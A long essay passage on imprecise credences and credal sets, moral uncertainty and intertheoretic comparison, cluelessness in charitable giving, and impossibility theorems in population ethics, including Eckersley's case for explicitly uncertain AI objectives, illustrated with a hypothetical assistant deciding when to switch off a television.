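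Comparing members with each other avoids the first two problems, though someone still has to choose a cutoff. *Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making* (2026) builds credal sets by relative likelihood, keeping a model if the probability it gave the data is at least a chosen fraction of what the best model gave. A fraction near 0 keeps everything, and a fraction of 1 keeps only the best fit. With a fraction of one half, the assistant that started with every credence in R3 keeps only the members that began at about 0.5 or below, and after ten "yes" answers none of them gives R3 more than 0.00002.

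Every value of R1's share predicts the answers equally well, so even the strictest cutoff leaves that share between 0.2 and 0.8, and weights on the set's members wouldn't change either. The repairs for belief inertia therefore allow the same learning from evidence as a sharp prior, but they leave the irreducible uncertainty unchanged.

### What the even split leaves out

Two assistants can both have a credence of 0.5 in R1 but base it on very different evidence. The designers of one followed thousands of viewers, asked them about their evenings in ways that everyone accepts as revealing, and found that half of those who answer like this woman fit R1 and half fit R2. The designers of the other didn't know the proportions and assigned 0.5 to each hypothesis. Credal sets represent this difference, since the first assistant's set contains only 0.5 and the second's runs from 0.2 to 0.8.

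This is the strongest point in favour of sets, and *Epistemic Learning from Imprecise Annotation* (2026) makes it in general terms for machine learning. It argues that a set encodes ignorance more directly, as an absence of knowledge, whereas a distribution carries assumptions beyond which hypotheses are plausible. The television case contains such an assumption. Suppose the designers had listed R2 as two hypotheses, one on which she values sleep for her health and one on which she values it for her work. An even split over three hypotheses gives R1 a probability of one third, and the assistant now switches the television off at eleven because the list is longer, although nobody has learned anything more about the woman.

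The ends of the range are also assumptions, and no evidence supports 0.2 over 0.25. In this example, though, the choice of ends matters less than the choice of a sharp credence. Raising the lower end from 0.2 to 0.25 or 0.3 leaves the same options permissible, while lowering the sharp credence from 0.5 to 0.45 changes what the assistant does. This isn't guaranteed in general. If the range started at 0.46, keeping the television on would be the only permissible option.

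Widening the range to everything between 0 and 1 would remove the arbitrary ends, but it would prevent the assistant from learning from a better question if one turned up. Suppose the designers accept her verdict the next morning as evidence, and that a woman who fits R1 says she is glad she stayed up on 80% of mornings, against 30% for one who fits R2. After ten mornings on which she is glad, every member of the original set gives R1 a credence above 0.999. The set with every credence between 0 and 1 hasn't narrowed at all. Elkin (2017), in *Imprecise Probability in Epistemology*, maintains that no other model represents complete ignorance better than imprecise probability does, yet concludes that each way of confirming theories with imprecise priors has substantive problems, and both points apply to the assistant.

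### Measuring what a question can teach

A defender of sharp priors can reply that a learner with a single distribution can also tell when a question is useless. The expected information gain of a question is the average reduction in uncertainty from its answer. For a sharp learner that has already rejected R3, asking about another episode has an expected gain of exactly zero bits, while the morning question has an expected gain of about 0.19 bits. The learner can compute both before asking either question, so it knows that its probability of 0.5 will never change unless somebody finds a different kind of question.

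The reply is correct as far as it goes, and it shows that a single distribution can also mark uncertainty as irreducible. A set can even hide such uncertainty if one measures only the forecasts. *Set-based v.s. Distribution-based Representations of Epistemic Uncertainty* (2026) lists measures of ignorance for both representations. The usual measure for distributions approximates mutual information, which is the expected gain just described, and one recent measure for credal sets uses the gap between upper and lower probabilities. If the assistant applies either measure to its forecast of her next answer, the result is zero, because every member assigns the same probability, 0.9. The disagreement appears only in the credences about R1 and R2.

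Another question about episodes has zero expected gain both for the assistant whose designers did the study and for the one whose designers split the credence evenly between the two hypotheses. Expected gain measures what an answer could still teach, not why the credence is 0.5. Stability, meaning how little a credence would change with new evidence, has the same limitation. A credence can be stable because there is a lot of evidence, as with a coin after a million tosses, or because there is none, as with the assistant's credence in R1.

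### A prior over the priors

The next reply is that the two assistants do differ, but that representing the difference doesn't require a set of probabilities. The second assistant can instead hold a distribution over R1's share, for example one spread evenly from 0.2 to 0.8. The first assistant puts all its weight on 0.5, so their formal descriptions now differ.

They still choose alike. Write s for R1's share and w(s) for the weight on it. An option worth V₁ under R1 and V₂ under R2 has the expected value

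∫ w(s)[sV₁ + (1 − s)V₂] ds = s̄V₁ + (1 − s̄)V₂,

where s̄ is the average share, here 0.5. The spread has dropped out. It drops out of learning as well, since the average probability of "R1 is right and she gives this answer" is s̄ times the probability of that answer under R1. A learner with a prior over priors therefore behaves in every choice, before and after any evidence, exactly as a learner that started at the average.

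*What Uncertainties Do We Need for Dynamical Systems?* (2026) gives a reason to expect this. Distributions over distributions are useful when the unknown is itself a distribution, such as the bias of a coin. When the unknown is an ordinary quantity, one subjective distribution over it is enough. Which reward function fits the woman is an unknown of the second kind, so adding a distribution over distributions would describe only the designers' hesitation.

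Both sides can cite this result. Defenders of sharp credences can say that the spread only describes the prior, which is useful to an auditor but irrelevant to choosing an act. If the designers want caution, they can assign lower utility to outcomes that would be bad for her and leave the credences alone. Defenders of imprecise credences can say that weighting the members of the set erases the feature the set was meant to preserve. An agent with a credal set can decline to act on 0.5 alone and choose one more episode because that option does tolerably well under every member.

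How much that is worth depends on the decision rule. Any option that E-admissibility permits is best under some member of the set, so some sharp learner would have chosen it too. One more episode is best only for shares between about 0.43 and 0.45, but choosing it by Γ-maximin doesn't commit the assistant to a share in that range, just as using security didn't commit the council to a hidden weighting. The choice does rely on Γ-maximin, though, which needs its own defence. When the uncertainty is about a fact that nobody can discover, the set therefore seems the better record of what the designers know, but it has no clear advantage in deciding what to do.

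### When there is no fact to discover

We have assumed so far that either R1 or R2 is right, but perhaps neither is. The woman may have no settled trade-off between sleep and television, just as the journey planner's user may have none between minutes and risk. In that case, a credence in R1 would not be about any fact.

Both defenses of the sharp prior are weaker here. The expected gain from asking a question is still zero, but the calculation doesn't distinguish a question that can't reveal the answer from one that has no answer. The prior over priors fares worse, because Levi's objection to putting weights on members of the set applies fully when no way of dividing probability between the two hypotheses is correct.

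The usual arguments that credences should obey the probability axioms are also less secure for moral claims. Vallinder finds that they mostly carry over, but only on the assumption that moral claims are true or false. Someone who thinks that a moral judgement expresses an attitude has to explain what a credence in it measures. Vallinder cites the philosopher Michael Smith (2002), who objects that moral judgements can vary separately in importance, confidence and stability, and that a simple theory of attitudes has too few variables to represent all three. Others have answered Smith, and Vallinder leaves the dispute open.

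A defender of sharp numbers can still defend 0.5 as a decision. The designers choose an exact trade-off for her because the assistant has to do something, and they don't claim to have discovered it. That is honest, and for a television it may be good enough, but it commits the designers to judgements she hasn't made. At 0.5, playing on beats one more episode by half a point, so the assistant would give up a quarter of a point of something else she cares about to keep the television on.

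A set can consist of the trade-offs she doesn't reject, so her judgments determine the ends of the range. Suppose she says, on reflection, that one more episode is clearly better than switching off at eleven. That preference holds only for weights on R1 above 3/7, or about 0.43, so the assistant removes the lower weights, which rules out switching off. She has no view on whether playing on is better than one more episode, so both options remain. She has decided part of the trade-off without giving evidence about which weight is correct, so this update isn't conditionalisation. The assistant has no grounds to decide the rest for her.

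## Moral theories that give only partial rankings

Moral theories can leave trade-offs open, just as the woman with the television left one open in her own life. Someone unsure which theory is right may have to combine several, including incomplete ones.

MacAskill and Ord defend the standard method for complete theories in *Why Maximize Expected Choice-Worthiness?* (2018). An option's choiceworthiness on a moral theory is the strength of the reasons for choosing it if that theory is right. Its expected choiceworthiness is the average over the theories, weighted by the agent's credence in each. On this method, the agent should choose the option with the highest expected choiceworthiness. MacAskill and Ord argue that moral uncertainty should be treated the same way as uncertainty about facts. Their character Sophie is sure that she must not eat an animal that is a person, but she doesn't know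 whether chickens are persons. She also doesn't know whether her doubt is about what chickens experience or about what it takes to be a person. They think it would be bizarre if her decision depended on which it was.

In another of their examples, Susan is a doctor with one dose of a drug and two dying patients, Anne, a woman, and Charlotte, a chimpanzee. The whole dose would either restore Anne to half of full health or cure Charlotte completely. Susan thinks a chimpanzee's welfare is equally likely to have no moral value or to count as much as a human's.

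| Option | Choiceworthiness if Charlotte's welfare has no value | Choiceworthiness if it counts fully | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole dose to Anne | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Half each | 49 | 98 | 73.5 |
| Whole dose to Charlotte | 0 | 100 | 50 |

MacAskill and Ord remark that a modified version of their view would work just as well with imprecise credences, and this holds in Susan's case. If q is her credence that Charlotte's welfare counts fully, splitting the dose has an expected value of 49 + 49q, compared with 50 for treating Anne and 100q for treating Charlotte. Splitting is best for every q between about 0.02 and 0.96, so it is best for every credence in a set from 0.2 to 0.8.

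Imprecision can also lie inside a single theory. Suppose Susan is certain of a theory on which a chimpanzee's welfare counts for less than a human's, but the theory sets no exact weight w and is compatible with any value from 0.2 to 0.8. Splitting the dose is then worth 49 + 49w, and the arithmetic is the same as before. But Susan's credence q could change if she heard a good argument for one of the two theories, whereas no argument could show her the true value of w, because it has none. Jennifer Rose Carr (2021), in *The Hard Problem of Intertheoretic Comparisons*, builds a model of moral uncertainty around this kind of imprecision. She compares it to the latitude of Chile, which spans 17 to 56 degrees south and so has no exact latitude to be uncertain about.

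### Rankings without numbers

Some moral theories seem to rank acts without scoring them. If one theory scores two acts at −83 and 23, and another only ranks the first above the second, an agent cannot average the two theories. The agent could count each theory's ranking as a vote, but then the first theory's gap of 106 points would matter no more than a gap of one. Or it could score each act by its place in the ranking. Suppose someone can give $5,000 to the Against Malaria Foundation, a charity that distributes bed nets, or give it $4,999, or bomb a school. Scores of 3, 2 and 1 would make the difference between the two donations as large as the difference between donating $4,999 and bombing the school.

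Carr uses these three options to argue that theories that only rank options may never deserve any credence. An adequate theory puts the bombing far below both gifts, even if it gives no exact figure for how far. She proposes representing such a theory by a set of choiceworthiness functions, each of which scores every option. The theory includes whatever holds on every function and leaves open anything on which they differ. The two extremes of this model are an exact theory, whose functions differ only in the choice of scale, and a bare ranking, whose functions have only the order in common.

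### Putting the functions on one scale

Choiceworthiness, like the scales in Levi's example, has no natural zero or unit. Scores of 10, 6 and 2 for three acts therefore carry the same information as 25, 17 and 9, the same scores doubled and raised by 5. A set of these two functions represents an exact theory, even though the first act scores 10 on one and 25 on the other.

Functions that really differ need a common scale. Suppose a theory has two functions, x and y, where x gives act A 5 and act B 1, and y gives A 0 and B 2. The lowest scores are 0 for A and 1 for B, so Γ-maximin selects B. Adding 10 to both of y's scores preserves y's ranking of the acts and the gap between them, but the lowest scores become 5 for A and 1 for B, so the rule selects A. Carr therefore allows a rescaling only if it applies to every function in the set at once. Adding 10 to all four scores gives lowest scores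 of 10 for A and 11 for B, so the rule still selects B.

Averaging across theories also requires a scale that the theories share. The council with the empty site could ignore units because it allowed every weighting of housing against green space. An agent with a credence of one half in each of two theories has fixed the weighting, so tripling one theory's scores can reverse the agent's choice. One of many proposals for setting the scale is to use as the unit a difference in value between two options that both theories agree on. Tarsney (2018), in *Intertheoretic Value Comparison*, argues that exact comparisons are often available within classes of theories that share principles, even if distant rivals such as Kantianism and utilitarianism remain incomparable. Carr calls this the easy problem and assumes that it can be solved.

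The scale between two exact theories may be imprecise. The philosopher Peter Singer argued that people in rich countries must give much of their income to the very poor. MacAskill and Ord roughly estimate that the difference between giving and not giving is at least 10 times as large if he is right as if he is wrong, and perhaps less than 100 times. For someone with a 5% credence in Singer's view, giving is worth 0.05r − 0.95 relative to keeping the money, where r is that ratio. This is −0.45 when r is 10 and 4.05 when r is 100, so giving is worse at one end of the range and better at the other, even though both theories and the credence are exact. Carr's model covers this case with a set containing one combined function for each ratio.

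### Which function goes with which

Carr's main puzzle remains even when the scale is fixed. Suppose an agent thinks two theories equally likely, and a set of two functions represents each. Carr reports the averages that follow, and these scores reproduce them:

| | Theory 1, function x | Theory 1, function y | Theory 2, function x | Theory 2, function y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Act A | 5 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
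| Act B | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 |

To use its credences, the agent has to take one function from each theory and average the two, weighting each by the credence in its theory. If the agent instead pooled the four functions and permitted any act that one of them ranks first, credences would no longer matter. An act would be permissible even if the only function that ranked it first belonged to a theory with a credence of one in a million.

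| Functions combined | Average for A | Average for B |
|---|---|---|
| x of theory 1, x of theory 2 | 4.5 | 1 |
| y of theory 1, y of theory 2 | 0 | 2 |
| x of theory 1, y of theory 2 | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| y of theory 1, x of theory 2 | 2 | 1.5 |

If the set contains the first two combinations, each act is best on one of them, so both are E-admissible. If it contains the last two, only A is E-admissible, and the Γ-maximin choice changes from B to A.

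Nothing in morality seems to favour either pairing. Someone who pictures each theory as a committee has to suppose that each member of the utilitarian committee has a counterpart on the Kantian one. But the theories are rivals, and Carr compares them to political parties that can't both win. The way utilitarianism might be made exact seems to place no constraint on how Kantianism might be. The common scale doesn't settle which pairing is right, because both pairings use the same scores.

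An agent with a single prior doesn't face this problem. If it puts equal weight on the two functions of each theory, A averages 2.5 on theory 1 and 2 on theory 2, which makes 2.25 overall, while B gets 1.5. How the functions are paired doesn't change these figures, because the average of a sum is the sum of the averages. This is an advantage, but on Carr's account the theory has no single correct version, so assigning weights would be a decision to make it exact, like the designers' choice of 0.5 for the woman with no settled trade-off.

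### Using only the bounds

One way to avoid pairing is to use only the highest and lowest scores that each theory gives an act. Carr illustrates this with two more acts and two more theories, again equally likely, but this time the pairing is given.

| | First combined function | Second combined function | Lower expectation | Average of each theory's lowest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Act A | 14 and 2, average 8 | 4 and 6, average 5 | 5 | 3 |
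| Act B | 8 and 4, average 6 | 0 and 12, average 6 | 6 | 2 |

Γ-maximin averages first and then takes the lowest result, so it selects B. The bounds-only rule takes the lowest score on each theory and then averages those scores, so it selects A, even though A's lowest scores, 4 and 2, come from different combined functions.

Carr finds two faults in such rules. They are more extreme than their counterparts, since a cautious rule of this kind always averages the worst scores. Like interval dominance, they also ignore how each function compares two acts, so they treat an improvement according to every function, such as resurfacing the mountain road, like any other difference between ranges.

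### Allowing every pairing

The agent could instead include every combination, which is all four rows in the case of x and y. This removes the arbitrary choice and lets the agent use the ordinary rules. But Γ-maximin then gives the same result as using the bounds, because the lowest average over all combinations is the average of the lowest scores. In the example with 14 and 2, allowing every pairing lowers A's lower expectation from 5 to 3 and B's from 6 to 2, so Γ-maximin switches from B to A.

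Carr objects that some theories do constrain one another. Suppose only self-realisation matters on one theory, and an act's self-realisation contributes anything from 1 to 4 points. A second theory treats self-realisation in exactly the same way but adds 1 point for the happiness the act produces. The act then scores from 2 to 5 on the second theory, and it should always score exactly 1 more than on the first. Allowing every pairing of scores adds combinations in which the act scores 4 on the first theory and 2 on the second.

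In her other example, a small gift to a friend shows some generosity and some thrift, while the alternative shows neither but produces slightly more happiness. Happiness matters on both of two equally likely theories, but generosity matters only on one and thrift only on the other, each by an indeterminate amount. Let happiness be worth 1 for the gift and 1.5 for the alternative, and let generosity and thrift each add anything from 0 to 3. If one of them is at 3 whenever the other is at 0, the gift averages 2.5 across the two theories and is the only admissible act. If every pairing is allowed, the set also includes a reward function on which both are at 0 and the gift averages only 1. The alternative then becomes permissible, and Γ-maximin requires it. Carr objects that generosity and thrift are both worthless on this function, although the agent is certain that one of them matters.

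The example about self-realisation is stronger because the two theories share a value, and that value determines the pairing. In the gift example, nothing connects the worth of generosity on one theory with the worth of thrift on the other, so we would need a reason to exclude the case where both are small. Even if both ranges started at 0.2 instead of 0, so that generosity and thrift always had some worth, the alternative would still be permissible.

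### Hypotheses about options

Carr accepts that some functions go together and others don't, but an agent may not know which do. If it added every combination it couldn't rule out, it would be mistaking its ignorance for the indeterminacy that the set represents. That mistake matters because one additional function can make a forbidden act permissible.

She therefore prefers a model without theories, which extends her earlier proposal for exact values. The agent spreads its credence over hypotheses about how choiceworthy the options really are, for instance that an act is indeterminate in value but definitely worse than another. Each hypothesis is an ordered list of functions, and the agent averages them position by position:

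Eᵢ(a) = Σ cr(U) · uᵢ(a),

where cr(U) is the credence in the list U and uᵢ is the function in its i-th position. The usual rules then apply to the averages E₁, E₂ and so on.

In the example with x and y, uncertainty about the pairing becomes an ordinary credence s that x goes with x. In the first position A is always ahead. In the second, A averages 2(1 − s) and B averages 1.5 + 0.5s, so B is E-admissible only if s is at least 0.2, and a lower credence in the pairing that favours B no longer makes B permissible.

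Carr calls the improvement conceptual rather than technical, and how large it is remains open to question. She rejects splitting theories more finely to record the pairing, because theories with identical sets of functions would then lead to different choices. But the lists (x, y) and (y, x) also contain the same functions, and swapping one for the other can change what the agent may do. She answers that people stipulate how these hypotheses relate when they describe them, so there is nothing to discover, but the stipulation still needs a basis. *Normative Uncertainty without Unjustified Value Comparisons*, a reply to her earlier paper, argues that her method doesn't solve the problem of justifying value comparisons, because that problem isn't specific to theories. The reply also describes a way to apply the method.

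### How much a wide set permits

If a theory only ranks options, the functions that represent it have no bounds, and Carr accepts that most rules then permit almost anything. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020), in *Moral Uncertainty*, show that even a tiny credence in such a theory can have this effect. They consider an agent that is 99.99% certain of utilitarianism and gives the remaining 0.01% to a theory on which one person's welfare cannot be compared with another's. The agent can save a hundred lives, worth 1,000,000 on utilitarianism, or prevent a different person's headache, worth 1. On the other theory neither option is better, so some function that fits it assigns a trillion to preventing the headache and 1 to saving the lives. With that function, preventing the headache has an expected choiceworthiness of about 100 million, against about one million for saving the lives. Maximality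 therefore permits the agent to prevent the headache and let the hundred people die.

Their solution is to rescale each function, before averaging, so that its scores for the available options have the same variance as utilitarianism's scores. Even the function that most disfavors saving lives then favors the headache only about as strongly as utilitarianism favors the lives, and saving the lives wins by roughly 9,999 to 1. Rescaling works by limiting how much any theory can have at stake. The theory itself sets no such limit, so choosing equal variance is a decision about how much influence each theory should have. Christian Tarsney objected that a theory on which pleasure and beauty are incomparable still agrees with utilitarianism about pleasure, so the two already share a scale. MacAskill and colleagues are not convinced that treating the two theories as incomparable is a mistake.

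Carr responds that when a verdict seems too permissive, either the rule is wrong or the theory contains more than a ranking. She suspects the latter in most cases. That is plausible for the school and the gifts, but it doesn't help when the set is wide because the evidence is poor.

Mogensen (2019) presents such a case in *Maximal cluelessness*, comparing the Against Malaria Foundation, which could save a young child's life for about $4,500 by a 2018 estimate, with the Make-A-Wish Foundation, which grants wishes to critically ill children at an average cost of $7,500. He argues that most of the difference in value between two acts lies in the distant future. Saving children might raise or lower the later population, and a larger population might speed up innovation or damage the environment. The effects on the risk of human extinction are tiny, but Mogensen cites Nick Bostrom's estimate that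 reducing that risk by a millionth of a percentage point is worth at least a hundred million lives.

On that estimate, a donation that saves one life does more harm than good if it raises the probability of extinction by more than one in ten quadrillion. Suppose an agent's credal set includes changes up to ten times that size in either direction, and the wish has no effect on the risk. The donation is then worth anything from −9 to 11 lives, and maximality permits the agent to pay for the wish instead. Mogensen expects the same result for many other comparisons, including those involving projects that aim to improve the distant future directly, because nobody can observe whether they succeed. He claims only that someone who wants to do the most good need not prefer either charity, not that Make-A-Wish is better.

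The most direct reply is to estimate the total effect anyway and choose the option with the highest expected value. *Complex cluelessness as credal fragility* (Lewis, 2023) reports that the philosopher Hilary Greaves, whose work Mogensen extends, allowed that this might be correct, while Mogensen regards it as naive. A sharp prior would produce an answer, but changing a single credence by one part in several quadrillion could reverse it, and no evidence comes close to supporting that precision.

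One can also argue that the set should be narrower. Mogensen admits he can't prove that it must be as wide as he supposes, since there is no accepted account of how wide a credal set should be. The set can't simply cover every chance that the evidence leaves open. In an example he takes from Joyce, a coin comes from an urn that contains, for every coin biased towards one side, another equally biased towards the other. The coin's chance of landing on a given side could be almost anything, but the right credence is exactly one half. The forum post *Brief notes on key limitations in Mogensen's Maximal Cluelessness* argues instead that Mogensen understates the uncertainty by leaving out considerations nobody has thought of yet, which makes it easier for sceptics to defend narrower credences.

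Other decision rules offer limited help. E-admissibility gives the same verdict on these two charities, but on a longer list it can exclude Make-A-Wish if each member of the set ranks some other project above it. For example, a member on which bed nets are expected to cause harmful population growth might rank family planning above Make-A-Wish. Mogensen raises this possibility but doubts that projects with sufficiently reliable effects exist. Even if they do, the agent still wouldn't know which of the remaining projects to fund. Γ-maximin usually selects one, but Mogensen thinks that rationality can't require such pessimism, even if it allows it.

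Mogensen argues only that maximality is plausible enough that nobody should draw conclusions inconsistent with it. Van Capelleveen (2022), in *Effective Altruism and Decision-Making for the Clueless*, argues that people shouldn't consider their uncertainty about rules for imprecise decisions when deciding what to do. If he is right, the possibility that maximality is correct doesn't change what a donor ought to do, though it may still limit what a philosopher can claim to have shown.

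Others accept the conclusion. *Should you go with your best guess?* defends indeterminate beliefs and allows that there may be no reason to consider most interventions good, bad or neutral in expectation for the distant future. Mogensen is inclined to accept the usual recommendations of effective altruists, who try to do as much good as possible with their money and time, but he can't find a decision theory that supports them without understating the uncertainty. Part of that uncertainty is about value rather than about what will happen. A donor who knew exactly how many more people would live because of a gift would still have to decide whether their existence made the world better.

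## Population ethics and Eckersley's uncertainty theorems

Mogensen's donor needs an answer from population ethics, the field that compares outcomes in which different numbers of people exist. Greaves (2017), in *Population axiology*, finds serious objections to every existing theory and explains that this is no coincidence, because philosophers have proved for several lists of attractive conditions that no theory satisfies the whole list. Choosing a theory therefore looks like choosing which intuition to give up.

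The computer scientist Peter Eckersley thought that machines should not make that choice. *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment* (Eckersley, 2019) discusses systems that divide up doctors' time, assess defendants' risk for courts or control weapons, all of which trade some lives against others. He argues that their objectives should be explicitly uncertain. In his view, learning the objective from people's answers doesn't help, because any complete ranking of outcomes that a system learns still breaks some condition on the list.

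### Four conditions in a circle

Most of these theorems come from the philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius. The simpler of the two that Eckersley presents has four conditions, each of which holds other things being equal.

| Condition | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Quality | Some population whose members all have the same very high welfare is at least as good as any population, however large, whose lives are barely worth living |
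| Dominance addition | Making everyone better off and adding people whose lives are worth living does not make a population worse |
| Inequality aversion | However many people are well off, if enough others are badly off, it is at least as good for everyone to share a level in between, even one just above the bottom |
| Egalitarian dominance | If two populations are the same size, and one is perfectly equal and everyone in it is better off than everyone in the other, it is better |

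A theory that violates the quality condition implies what Derek Parfit called the Repugnant Conclusion: for any population of excellent lives, there is a better one made up of lives barely worth living.

Thomas, in *Reconstructing Arrhenius's Impossibility Theorems*, reduces the proof to a few lines. Let 100 be an excellent life, 0 a neutral one, and 1, 2 and 3 lives barely worth living. Suppose that a million people at 100 are the population that the quality condition promises, and that 999 million badly-off people are enough for inequality aversion. (Other numbers would work in the same way.)

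| World | Who exists | Total welfare, in millions | Average welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few | 1 million people at 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Mixed | The same million at 101, and 999 million others at 1 | 1,100 | 1.1 |
| Twos | 1 billion people at 2 | 2,000 | 2 |
| Threes | 1 billion people at 3 | 3,000 | 3 |

Mixed is at least as good as Few by dominance addition, and Twos is at least as good as Mixed by inequality aversion. Threes is better than Twos by egalitarian dominance, so Threes is better than Few. But Few is at least as good as Threes by the quality condition.

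### Leaving comparisons undecided

A complete ranking can satisfy any three of the conditions, because dropping the fourth breaks the cycle and leaves the worlds in a single order.

| Condition cut | Ranking, worst to best | Theory that gives this ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Quality | Few, Mixed, Twos, Threes | Total view, which adds up everyone's welfare |
| Dominance addition | Mixed, Twos, Threes, Few | Average view |
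| Inequality aversion | Twos, Threes, Few, Mixed | Maximax, which looks only at the best-off person |
| Egalitarian dominance | Threes, Few, Mixed, Twos | None that anyone defends |

Eckersley's first theorem concerns rankings that may leave some pairs undecided. If such a ranking contradicts none of the conditions, it must leave at least two comparisons in the circle undecided. Suppose it left only one undecided, say the one between Threes and Few. By transitivity, the other three comparisons would make Threes better than Few, so that comparison would be decided after all, and in a way that contradicts the quality condition. The same argument works for any single gap, because the other three comparisons always connect its two ends.

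Two is also enough. Take the total view and the average view and keep only what they agree on. Both rank Twos above Mixed and Threes above Twos, so inequality aversion and egalitarian dominance hold. They disagree about Few and Mixed, and about Few and Threes, so dominance addition and the quality condition are undecided. Any two cuts give the same result, since each ranking breaks one condition and the other ranking satisfies it. (Few and Twos are undecided too, but no condition in the circle compares them.)

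This is a set of value hypotheses with no weights. If all four worlds are available, E-admissibility and maximality both permit Few and Threes and rule out Mixed and Twos, because Threes is better than either of those on both views. Neither rule requires an exchange rate between total and average welfare.

The proof relies on transitivity, which some philosophers would give up, but Arrhenius shows in *Population paradoxes without transitivity* how to prove the impossibility theorems without it. Allowing some populations to be incomparable doesn't satisfy every condition. In *An Impossibility Theorem in Population Axiology with Weak Ordering Assumptions*, Arrhenius (1999) derives a contradiction from a similar list of conditions without assuming that every two populations are comparable. If a condition requires one world to be ranked at least as good as another, a ranking that leaves the pair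 undecided doesn't meet it. Eckersley calls leaving such a pair undecided "uncertain satisfaction", a weaker standard than satisfaction.

Dominance addition is an exception when, as in Eckersley's wording, it requires only that the larger population isn't worse. If Few and Mixed are incomparable, Mixed isn't worse, so the condition is fully met. Only the quality condition is then unmet, and the ranking doesn't contradict it, because it doesn't place Threes above Few. A partial ranking can't do better here, and this result depends on there being no fact about which world is better. If there is such a fact but nobody knows it, one of the complete rankings is right and some condition is false.

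Parfit came to think that comparisons between worlds can be imprecise when values conflict, much as there may be no precise answer to whether Bach or Einstein was the greater genius. In *Population Ethics and Conflict-of-Value Imprecision*, Arrhenius tests this view on a longer chain, in which each round adds slightly worse-off people and then makes everyone equally well off. Parfit kept dominance addition, denied the Repugnant Conclusion and left the levelling steps undecided. Arrhenius replies that it's hard to find a conflict of values in a levelling step, since the best-off fall only from 101 to 99 while the others rise from 95 to 99.

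Eckersley's theorem shows that Parfit can attribute all the uncertainty to inequality aversion only because the long chain uses that condition many times. The circle of four worlds uses it only once. Keeping the other three conditions there makes Mixed better than Twos, so inequality aversion is false rather than undecided.

### Spreading the doubt

Eckersley's second theorem replaces gaps with probabilities. The agent now has a probability distribution over complete rankings, so each condition has some probability of being broken. He derives a lower limit from inequalities between the probabilities of the separate comparisons, but there is a shorter proof. Let v₁, …, vₙ be the probabilities that the n steps of a circle are broken. Their sum is the expected number of broken steps. Every complete ranking breaks at least one, so

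v₁ + v₂ + … + vₙ ≥ 1,

and the largest of the n numbers must be at least 1/n. Spreading probability evenly over the n cuts reaches this limit exactly, because each cut breaks one step. In the circle of four worlds the limit is 1/4.

| Distribution over the cuts | Quality | Dominance addition | Inequality aversion | Egalitarian dominance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half each on the total and average views | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 0 |
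| One third on each theory with defenders | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0 |
| One quarter on each cut | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 |

The two theorems therefore imply that doubting as few conditions as possible requires two rankings, while minimising the largest doubt about any one condition requires all four. An unweighted set of all four would leave every pair of worlds unordered, since each pair appears in both orders.

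Getting the largest doubt down to 1/4 also means giving a probability of 1/4 to a ranking on which a billion people at welfare level 2 are better than a billion people at welfare level 3. Someone who is sure of egalitarian dominance can't get the largest doubt below 1/3. Eckersley suggests that later work might weight the conditions by importance, and this example is a reason to do so.

The limit also applies to steps, which can greatly outnumber conditions. Thomas reconstructs another theorem from the quality condition, egalitarian dominance and a condition called quantity, which says that a large enough increase in numbers can make up for a slight fall in everyone's welfare. Lowering welfare from 100 to 2 one point at a time uses quantity 98 times, and the other two conditions complete a circle of 100 steps. An agent that spreads its probability evenly over the 100 ways to cut the circle,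 each of which rejects one step, gives each step only a 1% chance of being false. But rejecting any of the 98 quantity steps means rejecting quantity, so this agent is 98% sure that quantity is false. Each complete ranking breaks at least one of the three conditions, so the limit for conditions is 1/3.

Probabilities give an agent more to act on than gaps do. One rule Eckersley proposes is to take the action most likely to be best if it leads the second by some margin, and otherwise to ask for supervision. Suppose the margin is 20 points and the agent gives each of the four cuts a probability of 1/4. Offered all four worlds at once, it finds them equally likely to be best and asks for supervision. Offered them in pairs, it swaps Few for Mixed, Mixed for Twos, Twos for Threes and Threes for Few, each time 75% confident that the swap is an improvement. If it paid a little for each swap, it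 would return to Few with less money, even though its probabilities are consistent. A rule that compares whole plans avoids this, as it did for the mayor.

### Why an average does not escape

An agent with a single prior would weight the theories and maximise expected choiceworthiness. But a weighted average of value functions gives each world a number, so it ranks worlds completely and transitively. The impossibility theorem therefore applies to the average as well as to the original functions.

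Suppose an agent is evenly split between the total and average views. It needs an exchange rate k, the number of millions of units of total welfare that one point of average welfare is worth. Each score below is total welfare in millions plus k times average welfare, and equals twice the agent's expected value.

| k | Few | Mixed | Twos | Threes | Conditions broken among these worlds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
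| 1 | 200 | 1,101.1 | 2,002 | 3,003 | Quality |
| 15 | 1,600 | 1,116.5 | 2,030 | 3,045 | Quality, dominance addition |
| 50 | 5,100 | 1,155 | 2,100 | 3,150 | Dominance addition |

With k = 15, the average breaks two conditions, although each of the views it combines breaks only one. Even with k = 50, the average meets the quality condition only because Threes has a small population. With more than 1.65 billion people at 3, that world would rank above Few, and for any k a large enough population would have the same effect. Eckersley makes the same point about exchange rates that suit the present population but would stop working for a much larger one. He adds that curved weightings of total welfare don't help if they are unbounded.

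Greaves and Ord, in *Moral uncertainty about population axiology*, examine what maximising expected value implies as populations grow. Suppose one person with a welfare of 1 could join N people who average 100. This raises total welfare by 1 and lowers average welfare by 99/(N + 1). If one unit of total welfare counts as much as one unit of average welfare, an agent with 1% credence in the total view and 99% in the average view will favour the addition once N exceeds 9,800. A different exchange rate or a lower nonzero credence in the total view changes the threshold, but there is always some N above which the agent favours the addition.

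The same thing happens with human extinction. Greaves and Ord suppose that humanity will last another million years with seven billion new people per century, and that giving up 0.1% of the present generation's welfare would cut the risk of imminent extinction by 1 in 100,000. If the total view and a theory that counts only present people value present people's welfare equally, the total view favours the sacrifice 99 times as strongly as the other theory opposes it. An agent should then make the sacrifice even if its credence in the total view is slightly more than 1% of its credence in the other theory. The result is less clear if the agent rescales the theories to give them equal influence, as MacAskill and colleagues did.

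Strictly, the winner is a critical-level view, which subtracts a fixed amount from each person's welfare before summing. The total view is the case where that amount is zero. A credence of 40% in the total view and 10% in a critical level of α has the same effect as 50% in a critical level of α/5. Critical-level views have unwelcome results of their own. In an example from Arrhenius's 1999 paper, with a critical level of 10, adding ten people at 5 is worth −50 and adding one person at −10 is worth −20, so adding the person with a bad life counts as better.

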